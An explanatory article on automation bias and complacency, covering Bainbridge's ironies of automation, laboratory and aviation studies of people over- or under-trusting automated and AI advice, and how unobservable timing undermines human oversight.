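# Automation bias and the delegation of critical decisions to systems whose timing people cannot observe

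## What automation bias is and why the timing of a decision matters

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated system's advice, or do nothing when it gives no alert, without adequately checking other available evidence. For example, a driver might follow her navigation program into a street closed by a clearly visible barrier. Much of the early research concerned pilots, but the same problem arises wherever a person supervises a machine and has the authority to overrule it, such as in a power station's control room, on a hospital ward, or in a warehouse where software assigns shifts.

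Supervision of this kind depends on the supervisor learning of a decision in time to respond. With many automated systems this is not possible, because observers cannot tell when the system decides or acts, and some of its actions are irreversible.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies of automation bias, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a falling oxygen reading on the screen because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when a pharmacist dispenses the adult dose that a program proposes, although the prescription gives the patient's age as six. Skitka counts both people who never look at the other evidence and people who look at it but discount it as making commission errors. This last difference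 matters because a reminder to check the prescription helps only a pharmacist who has not read it.

Skitka's participants were told that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not, so following the aid against a gauge was plainly an error. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to say how much checking is adequate, because people rarely have such a guarantee and checking every output would cancel much of the benefit of the machine. Relying on it may therefore be reasonable even when the result is bad. Participants with an aid missed more of the events it failed to signal than those without one, but they responded correctly to more events overall. Automation bias is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits of an aid, and doesn't prove that people would do better alone.

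Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring automation less often than the situation warrants, so the person misses its failures or notices them late. An operator who used to check a tank every ten minutes but now checks it hourly, because the controller has worked well for months, has become complacent. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The nurse in the example above shows automation bias in Skitka's usage but complacency in theirs. Error rates reported under the same label in different studies may therefore measure different things.

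A person is out of the loop when they have stopped following a system for so long that they no longer know what it is doing well enough to take over. For example, a pilot is out of the loop if the autopilot disconnects and she has to work out the aircraft's speed and heading before she can fly it.

How far this happens may depend on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the information gathering, choosing and acting the machine does. A navigation program that only draws a map has a low degree of automation, one that also picks the route has a higher degree, and a car that drives the route has a higher one still. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, already treated the operator's control of remote undersea vehicles as a function of the degree of automation. Many designers continued to assign each task entirely to either the person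 or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored the levels in between, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why supervision goes wrong is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* recounts that managers, designers and regulators were then calling for human operators to be removed from such systems to eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that this could not work. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not think how to automate. Those tasks tend to be hard and rare, and they usually come up when something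 has already gone wrong.

Bainbridge then asked what an operator needs in order to take over, and found that automation erodes each of these things. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly and when to act. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If the process then goes wrong, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own misjudged action.

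Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had gained their skills through manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

Operators also need short-lived knowledge of what the plant is doing now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the state of the process. Someone who must take over from an automatic controller at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

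Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on to watch an automated system and call for help when needed. She cited mid-twentieth-century vigilance experiments, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Even with an alarm, somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

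Bainbridge's conclusion implies that the most reliable automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in. Simulators help only partly, since they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She suggested training operators in general strategies for unfamiliar events and letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

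Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and observations from industry, with no new experiment, and Bainbridge noted some limits to its argument. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the automation can shut it down and nobody has to take over. If alarms come throughout the day, the operators stay in practice. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that seldom fail and cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge also recognized that automation can improve performance, citing a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator.

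Strauch, a retired accident investigator, judged in 2017 that the problems Bainbridge described were still unresolved. He counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016, which shows its influence but not that it was right. A series of later accidents in which operators met those problems is better evidence for his judgment. More recently, the software essay *AI and the ironies of automation* has applied her argument to AI agents, programs that do office work while a person monitors them.

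### Three ways in which timing becomes unobservable

A machine makes a decision at the moment its program determines what will happen unless something intervenes. People miss that moment in three ways.

Bainbridge pointed out that a computer with fully specified rules decides more quickly than a person and takes more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time whether it is following the rules correctly. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She argued that if operators must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a rate they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. For failures that unfold within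 a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

A system may also act without a visible sign, sometimes very slowly. Suppose a tank has a small leak and an automatic controller that holds the water level steady. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour, and the level on the operator's display does not change. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the level drops. The operator then faces a sudden emergency caused by a fault that began the day before. Bainbridge called this camouflage, because the automation compensates for a disturbance until the trend is beyond control. People's performance declines gradually under strain, which engineers often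 count as a human strength. Bainbridge considered the same property a hazard in a machine and asked that automatic systems "fail obviously". She also proposed that the automation monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, which in this case would mean an alert about the valve long before the level changed.

Lastly, a system may decide at one time and report later. For example, a recruitment program scores each application on the evening it arrives, and the recruiter sees a ranked list the following week. The scoring isn't too fast for the recruiter to follow, and the program may well keep a record of each score. But the recruiter reviews a finished result at a time somebody else chose, and by then the program may have sent rejections to the lowest-ranked applicants.

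### Decision, effect and the point of no return

Whether a late report does harm depends on what has become irreversible in the meantime. Suppose a customer's budgeting program pays her bills. On Monday the program schedules a payment of 900 pounds to a builder for six o'clock on Friday morning, and the bank accepts cancellations until midnight on Thursday. The moment of decision is on Monday. The moment of effect is six o'clock on Friday, when the money leaves the account. The point of no return, the last moment at which stopping or reversing an action still prevents the harm, is midnight on Thursday, six hours before anything visible happens.

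If the program notifies the customer at seven on Friday morning, the notice is accurate but arrives one hour after the payment and seven hours after her last chance to stop it. A notice on Tuesday would have left her more than two days to act. If the builder willingly returns mistaken payments, the point of no return comes after the payment, and even Friday's notice is useful.

The example also shows why slowing a machine down is only a partial remedy. A delay separates the moments that high speed runs together, but the operator of the leaking tank already had many hours in which to act and did not know they were passing. The customer had most of a week. She needed a sign before Thursday midnight, and a slower program that still reported only afterwards would not have given her one.

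### Advice, veto and action that nobody reviews

The customer's formal role determines what happens if she does nothing. Under an advisory arrangement, the program proposes the payment and waits for her to accept it. Under a veto arrangement, it announces the payment and makes it unless she objects in time. It may also pay without review, and she learns of the payment afterwards or never.

Inattention has opposite results in the first two cases. If a customer ignores her messages for a week, a program that requires her consent will pay the builder late, while one that pays unless she objects will pay him anyway. With a veto, it therefore matters a great deal whether she can see that the period for objecting has begun. If that period is shorter than the time she needs to notice, understand and act, she has no chance to review the payment, even if the rules call it a review period.

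Requiring acceptance protects her only if she examines what she accepts. If she approves every proposal, she approves the program's errors too. Bainbridge saw little point in an operator who only passes on a computer's instructions, since a more reliable device could do that. She also noted that people who follow advice get no practice in thinking the problem through. Careful review has drawbacks too. Bainbridge cited a study in which the operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their workload, and the whole system performed worse with the computer's help than without it.

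Researchers and practitioners explain failures of oversight in four main ways, each favouring a different response. Some blame the limits of human attention and judgement. Others blame machines whose workings are hidden, so that even an attentive operator has nothing to notice. A third group argues that people often see that a decision is wrong but comply because they lack the power to contest it, as can happen when software rates or dismisses workers. A fourth argues that some decisions are too fast for people, who should set the limits beforehand and stay out of the decisions themselves. Three unresolved questions of fact divide these views. The first is whether trained crews lose track of automation as laboratory participants do. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, report that human factors models have shown "little utility" in predicting how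 well operators perform. The second is whether people can take back a decision once they have delegated it and lost the practice of making it. The third is which measures actually restore monitoring and control.

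## The view that over-trust comes from limits of attention and judgement

Raja Parasuraman, Dietrich Manzey, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who first measured automation bias, looked for its cause in the supervisor. In work that began with aircraft cockpits, they argued that people divide limited attention among their tasks and withdraw it from whatever seems to be running well. They also argued that people faced with a complicated display look for a short cut, and that a machine's recommendation is a convenient one. A supervisor who misses a fault for these reasons need not be lazy or badly trained, since most competent people in her position would have missed it too.

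### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They did two by hand, keeping a drifting marker on a target and moving fuel between tanks. An automated routine did the third, watching the engine gauges and correcting abnormal readings. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch themselves. For one group, it caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 56% or 88%. For the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Each person worked for four half-hour sessions.

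When the automation's reliability was constant, people detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about twenty minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability was constant.

In the two experiments, detection fell sharply only when people had other work and the machine behaved consistently. People with nothing else to do read the gauges almost perfectly, so the gauges were legible. The group with varying automation had the same three tasks and still caught most failures, so the workload was not too heavy. In the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this pattern holds generally: complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, it affects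 experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

Even the better routine in this experiment missed one malfunction in eight, too many for use in an aircraft. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who had several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it happened near the end of the session than near the beginning. This design is closer to jobs where the first serious fault follows months of normal operation, although half an hour is still much shorter than that.

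In *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested twenty people in a driving simulator while an automated system controlled their speed. When another car merged in front of them, the system failed to respond, and only half of the drivers took over. With twenty people and one emergency, the true proportion could plausibly be between about a quarter and three quarters, but even a quarter of drivers failing to take over would be worrying on a motorway.

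Reports from real flights also suggest that competing tasks matter. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes how Jones and Endsley sorted 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for American flight crews and controllers. Failure to monitor was the largest problem, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation came up less often. These proportions are only a rough guide, because people file the reports voluntarily and explain their own lapses. A pilot may also find it easier to admit that she was busy than that she trusted a machine too much.

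### Students and pilots with a decision aid

The monitoring experiments examine what people do when a machine gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, also tested what people do when it gives wrong advice. Students flew a simplified simulator using gauges, and some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. On the six occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

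Results from professional pilots are stronger evidence than results from students, who have little to lose in a simulator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. 75% of the pilots using this checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

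*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator test of 25 airline pilots. The pilots missed slightly more than half of the automation failures that the simulator did not announce. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut down the engine, although no other instrument showed a fire. Yet they said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. Several remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. An investigator who relies on interviews after an accident could therefore wrongly conclude that the crew had checked the warning.

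In this experiment, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. By contrast, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice from an AI system reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, but the inexperienced ones followed it more. Experience may improve people's judgement about the case, which would reduce over-trust, but it may also give them a longer record of the machine being right, which would increase it.

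People may be reluctant to start relying on a machine and then slow to stop, which complicates the idea that they simply trust machines too much. Gawron describes an experiment in which Riley let students choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. Only 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, but the proportion did not fall after the system had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

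### How attention and trust affect each other

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings in a model with a feedback loop. A person's attitude to technology, the machine's record and the pressure of other work determine how much attention the person gives the machine. Suppose a hospital pharmacist starts by checking every dose a new program proposes. After a month without errors she checks one in two, because the queue is long. Nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so she checks one in five. If she notices an error, she checks more carefully for a while, then gradually checks less again.

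The correction depends on her noticing errors. The less she checks, the fewer she finds, and the better the program seems to be. If its mistakes harm patients weeks later on another ward, she may never connect the harm with the program. Timing she cannot observe therefore makes the loop worse, although the model mostly concerns cockpits and control rooms, where failures become apparent quickly.

In this model, attention can lapse even while a person is looking at the evidence, so someone may read a gauge that contradicts the automated system without taking in what it means. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that little evidence distinguishes this lapse from understanding the gauge but giving it too little weight.

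Skitka and Mosier put more emphasis on mental effort. They described the automated cue as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They drew on the idea that people are cognitive misers, who avoid effortful thought when an easier method gives an acceptable answer. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast this with excessive trust, in which people follow the machine because they think it is more capable than they are. Skitka's results give some support to both explanations. When participants could see all the relevant data at once, those who believed that computers were superior were much more likely to follow wrong advice. When the data took some effort to collect, that belief mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more.

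Trust also depends on things other than performance. Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one before they had used either. Seeing the aid make mistakes can reduce that trust. But participants' trust rose again when they were told why the aid might err, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did. Explaining how a program can go wrong may therefore reassure people when it was meant to make them careful.

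The difficulty of checking a machine's answer probably contributes to automation bias, alongside workload. If divided attention were the whole cause, bias should disappear when people have only one task, as complacency did in the 1993 experiment. But Lyell and Coiera reviewed studies of doctors who interpreted heart traces or looked for tumours on scans, with no competing task, and found automation bias there too. Checking the machine's answer in these tasks means doing the difficult part of the work again, whereas someone watching a gauge can see at a glance that the needle is in the red zone.

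### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

Jovchevski and colleagues propose dividing automation bias by how the person treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence, as when a loan officer accepts a program's rejection without opening the applicant's file. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when the officer reads the file, judges the applicant creditworthy and still rejects her because the program did.

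They count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise for the role could, with reasonable effort, recognize it as contradictory. If the officer has forty seconds for each application and the file takes ten minutes to read, she cannot use the evidence in it, so her error does not count as automation bias. This restriction is useful because without it an employer could set an impossible workload and blame the resulting errors on the psychology of the staff.

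Their example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support. The students had looked up less of the information that would have shown that the advice was wrong.

Strong bias is harder to demonstrate, because an experimenter has to know what the person believed just before receiving the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a game studied by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which each player had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger. Players saw the stranger's record and judged what he would do. Some then received advice to cooperate, labelled as coming from an AI or from an expert. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of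 those given no advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those given advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, whatever the person feels about her own ability. This is their answer to the objection that these players were being sensible, not biased, because someone who is unsure of her own judgement and has good experience of a machine ought to give its answer more weight. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income. He defers to the scoring program because it has usually been right, although he knows it learned from data with few such applicants. His uncertainty is reasonable, but the lack of similar applicants in the data gives him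 a specific reason to distrust the program in this case.

The reply succeeds for the loan officer, who knows about the flaw, but it is less convincing for someone who has no reason to doubt the aid. If an aid is right nine times in ten and its user seven times in ten, a user who always defers will sometimes abandon a correct judgement but will still make fewer errors than if she never deferred. Counting abandoned correct judgements is therefore not enough to establish strong bias. A researcher also has to show that the user had some way to tell bad advice from good.

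### When it is reasonable not to check

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. A person monitoring several things cannot watch them all constantly, so even the best schedule of checks will miss something. Moray and Inagaki argued that infrequent checking is an error only if it falls below the optimal rate, which depends on how often the system fails, how serious each failure is, and how much effort each check takes. Experimenters therefore need to work out that rate before they can call a participant complacent.

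Suppose a program makes routine scheduling decisions in an office and is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. A person can check a decision perfectly in one minute, and an undetected mistake costs 500 minutes of work to put right. Write p for the probability of a mistake, L for the loss it causes and c for the cost of a check. Checking pays on average only if

p × L > c.

If the system makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 decisions and each mistake wastes 500 minutes, the expected loss per decision (p × L) is half a minute, which is less than the one minute a check takes. Over 1,000 decisions, checking every one takes 1,000 minutes, twice the average time lost by checking none. A supervisor is therefore right never to check, but when a mistake happens, she will look negligent to anyone who sees only that case.

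Checking becomes worthwhile if the loss from a mistake exceeds 1,000 minutes or the program errs more than once in 500 decisions. This calculation assumes that the check finds every mistake in time to prevent the loss. If it finds only 60% of mistakes, its expected benefit falls to 0.3 minutes. A check made after the point of no return still takes a minute but has no benefit.

Real supervisors rarely know p. Suppose the office has recorded 1,000 decisions without a mistake. A program that makes, on average, three errors per 1,000 decisions would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. At that error rate, the expected loss per decision would be 1.5 minutes, and checking would be worthwhile. A supervisor who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence she needs to judge whether she was right to stop. Some checking is therefore worth doing even when each check, considered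 alone, takes more time than it saves.

The calculation is unreliable when a loss is irreparable. An average is a good guide for someone who faces the same choice many times and can make up for bad results with good ones. If the program administers a drug and the mistake is fatal, the minutes saved on the other 999 patients do not compensate for the death. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 unchecked decisions is about 63%. The supervisor therefore needs to know which decisions are irreversible. If only ten of the 1,000 are, she can check those in ten minutes and reasonably leave the other 990 unchecked.

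Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Detecting 33% of failures is poor compared with 82%, but the comparison alone does not show that people should have spent more time on the gauges, because doing so could have worsened their tracking or fuel management. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tried to set a standard for how much people should check. They asked people to supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and worked out which readings a person had to inspect to confirm each diagnosis. On average, participants inspected fewer readings than that. However, this standard requires complete verification, which may be more checking than is optimal if the aid is usually right.

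The commission errors are harder to defend as a sensible way to save effort. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were accurate and had them on the same screen as the wrong advice, so a check would have taken only a moment. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had much more at stake, and they could have checked another instrument in a few seconds. But a slow response to a real engine fire would also have been dangerous, and the pilots may have judged that delay was the greater risk.

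### Whether complacency is a cause or a label

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar word that seems to explain an event but only renames it. For example, an investigator concludes that a crew did not notice a failing system because they were complacent, but his only evidence of complacency is that they did not notice. No evidence could count against such an explanation, and it replaces questions about what the crew was doing and what the display showed.

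Gawron quotes the Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition of complacency as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance". An analyst who reads a pilot's report cannot measure self-satisfaction, so he must infer it from the lapse he is trying to explain.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a twenty-item questionnaire to measure in advance how prone people are to complacency. One item, for example, asked whether cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. Prinzel and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Students who scored above the median did worse at monitoring, as the researchers expected, but they also did worse at tracking, which was not automated. Complacency scores correlated with scores for proneness to boredom (0.60) and for everyday lapses such as missing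 road signs (0.71). The questionnaire may well have picked out people who lose concentration easily at any task.

Parasuraman and Manzey's reply does not depend on such a trait. They treat complacency as something an observer can measure directly, by recording how often people look at a display, which readings they open, and how many failures they detect compared with people who do the same task by hand. This makes the concept testable. The prediction was that people would detect failures poorly when the automation was steady and they had competing tasks, and well when either condition was absent, and the 1993 experiments could have shown otherwise.

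This reply is persuasive for laboratory studies, where an experimenter can vary the workload and count glances. It is much less persuasive for accident reports, because an investigator usually has one crew, one outcome and no comparison group. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint applies in full when an investigator writes that the crew was complacent. It would be better to record what the crew looked at and what else they had to do at the time.

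### Experts who correct AI output

Most of the classic experiments used aids that followed fixed rules, on tasks whose right answers anyone could read from a gauge. Three studies published in 2026 asked experts to correct or combine their judgement with the output of an AI, or of something they believed to be one. The results do not all support the same view.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so the suggestion was three points harsher than the fair grade of 8. In the other only one was correct, so the suggestion was three points more lenient than the fair grade of 2. The researchers told some teachers that the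 suggested grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.386 points from the fair grade if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.586 points if they thought it came from an AI. When it was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The averages were then 1.930 points with the human label and 1.813 with the AI label, according to the news site Silicon Canals, which took them from the paper's table.

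The AI label is widely reported to have increased the error by 22%. That figure comes from a regression model, which estimates the label's effect at 0.302 points. The difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or about 14%. The labels were assigned to teachers at random, so the two estimates should be similar, and the larger one deserves some caution. Monash Business School's account of the research, *AI blind spot*, presents the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but the main measure was how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade.

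On average, teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still ended up almost 1.4 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was wrong by three, even though the marks beside the answers made the fair grade easy to work out. Most of the remaining error therefore has nothing to do with AI. People stay close to whatever number they are given, a tendency psychologists call anchoring, and the AI label added a smaller amount of error in one of the two versions. Some teachers may also have given credit for effort, which the researchers' measure would count as an error.

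The reason for the difference between harsh and lenient grades is uncertain. Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. Goulas and colleagues report that perceived ability and responsibility account for more than half of the effect in the harsh version. But teachers in their study rated the AI lower than the human grader in both versions, and rated it about the same whether it was harsh or lenient. If strictness had impressed them, they should have rated the harsh AI higher. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

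Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade. The study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, planned for 600 teachers in two main groups, while the published experiment has 1,339 teachers in four groups. The effect was found for only one direction of error, and the experiment used hypothetical students and had no consequences for anyone, so it needs repeating before schools base a policy on it.

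Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI model that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again with the AI's prediction in view. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum proportion of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test.

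The AI improved the estimates overall. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points, and with the limit it fell from 15.29 to 12.23. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 cases the AI corrected an expert who had been wrong. Rosbach and colleagues use the 7% as their rate of automation bias. That rate includes cases in which the AI was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher.

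Their analysis also shows that the errors arose because the experts' final estimates gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would tend to settle near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Moving halfway towards a second opinion can be reasonable, since it reduces the average error if that opinion is about as good as one's own. The experts gave less weight to poor predictions but could not disregard them entirely.

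Time pressure did not change how often these reversals happened, which was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. It did seem to make them worse, with the average error rising from 19.42 to 27.79 percentage points, but the researchers did not test this rise for significance because there were so few cases. Across all the aided estimates, the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence in her aided decisions is poor evidence that she has checked them.

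Jovchevski and colleagues cite an earlier report of this experiment as evidence of strong bias, because the experts followed the AI against their own correct assessments. The design does not support so strong a conclusion, because the experts had made those assessments two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Some would probably have changed their answers even without help, particularly for images close to the 25% threshold, but no group repeated the task unaided, so the experiment cannot show how many. The game with the stranger is better evidence, because the players' judgement and their choice were only moments apart.

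Experts do not always trust AI too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, although background information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which can produce overconfidence.

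Suppose a radiologist initially thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, then raises her estimate to 70% after reading a scan, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two had independent evidence, their agreement would justify a probability of about 84%. If both estimates rest on the same shadow on the scan, the probability should stay near 70%. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight and also treats its evidence as independent of hers could trust it too little when it disagrees with her and too much when it agrees. Urging her to trust the AI less would make the first error worse, while urging her to trust it more would not correct the second.

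## The view that machines conceal what they are doing: evidence from aviation

Most of the experiments on over-trust gave people evidence that the machine was wrong, such as a gauge or a set of marked answers, and recorded how often they failed to use it. Outside the laboratory, that evidence may be missing, scattered or late. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods, Ohio State University researchers who studied airline pilots, argued that many failures of oversight happen because operators lose track of automation that gives them poor feedback about what it is doing, what it will do next and when.

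Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where flight recorders preserve what each system did and investigators publish their findings.

### Norman's case against silent automation

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. Without an autopilot, the aircraft would have begun turning to the right and the crew would have felt it. As with Bainbridge's leaking tank, the automatic system masked the fault by compensating for it, until the autopilot could correct the turn no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

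In another of his cases, a flight engineer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although all three engines were drawing from a different one. While the engineer went to look at the wing, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot had been turning it to hold the wings level as fuel poured out of one side, and neither pilot had noticed. By the time the engineer came back to report the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

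Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low and received no answer. This did not alarm him, because the captain, who also ran the airline and had just hired him, rarely answered. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. United Airlines had earlier asked captains to feign subtle incapacity during simulated approaches, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman concluded that the danger comes from missing feedback, whether from a machine or a colleague, and not from automation itself.

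He then asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands the aircraft to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine loses power, the first officer would make the same corrections as the autopilot, but where the autopilot makes them without comment, he would probably remark that he keeps having to correct more and more. That remark alone would make the captain look, even if the first officer didn't know the cause.

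The comparison describes persuasively what a good colleague does, but the Cape Cod crew shows that colleagues do not always do it. Norman's cases also can't show how often silent automation causes harm, since he chose them to illustrate his argument. He acknowledged that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. He thought the automation of the time was capable enough to take over the work but not to comment on it as a person would, so designers should make it either simpler or more capable. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide the right kind of feedback. He did not think adding alarms would solve the problem, because cockpits already had too many unreliable ones.

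### Flight modes and changes nobody commanded

An airliner's automatic flight system has many modes, each of which controls the aircraft by a different rule. In "vertical speed" mode, for example, the pilot sets a rate of climb, such as 2,000 feet a minute, and the system holds it. In "level change" mode, the system climbs or descends to a chosen altitude while holding a chosen speed, and the rate of climb depends on the engines' thrust. Short labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active.

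Some modes change without a command. Suppose a pilot has asked for a climb so steep that the aircraft is losing speed. To prevent a stall, the system switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode and lowers the nose, which sharply reduces the climb rate. The system may also change mode because the aircraft has reached a target, such as the altitude at which it should level off. Both changes happen when a condition is met, so a pilot who wants to see one happen has to predict when that will be.

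Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate an automated system's behaviour. On a simple device, such as an early word processor, the mode only matters when the user does something, and a mistake usually shows at once. An aircraft keeps flying according to its active mode whether or not the pilot acts, and the effects of selecting the wrong mode may not appear for a long time.

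Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore. The pilot put the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the system lowers the nose to keep up speed, ignoring the altitude limits programmed earlier. One of the three ways to enter this mode was indirect. Choosing a lower altitude also switched the mode if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not realize he was that close, expected no change and so did not check the label. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

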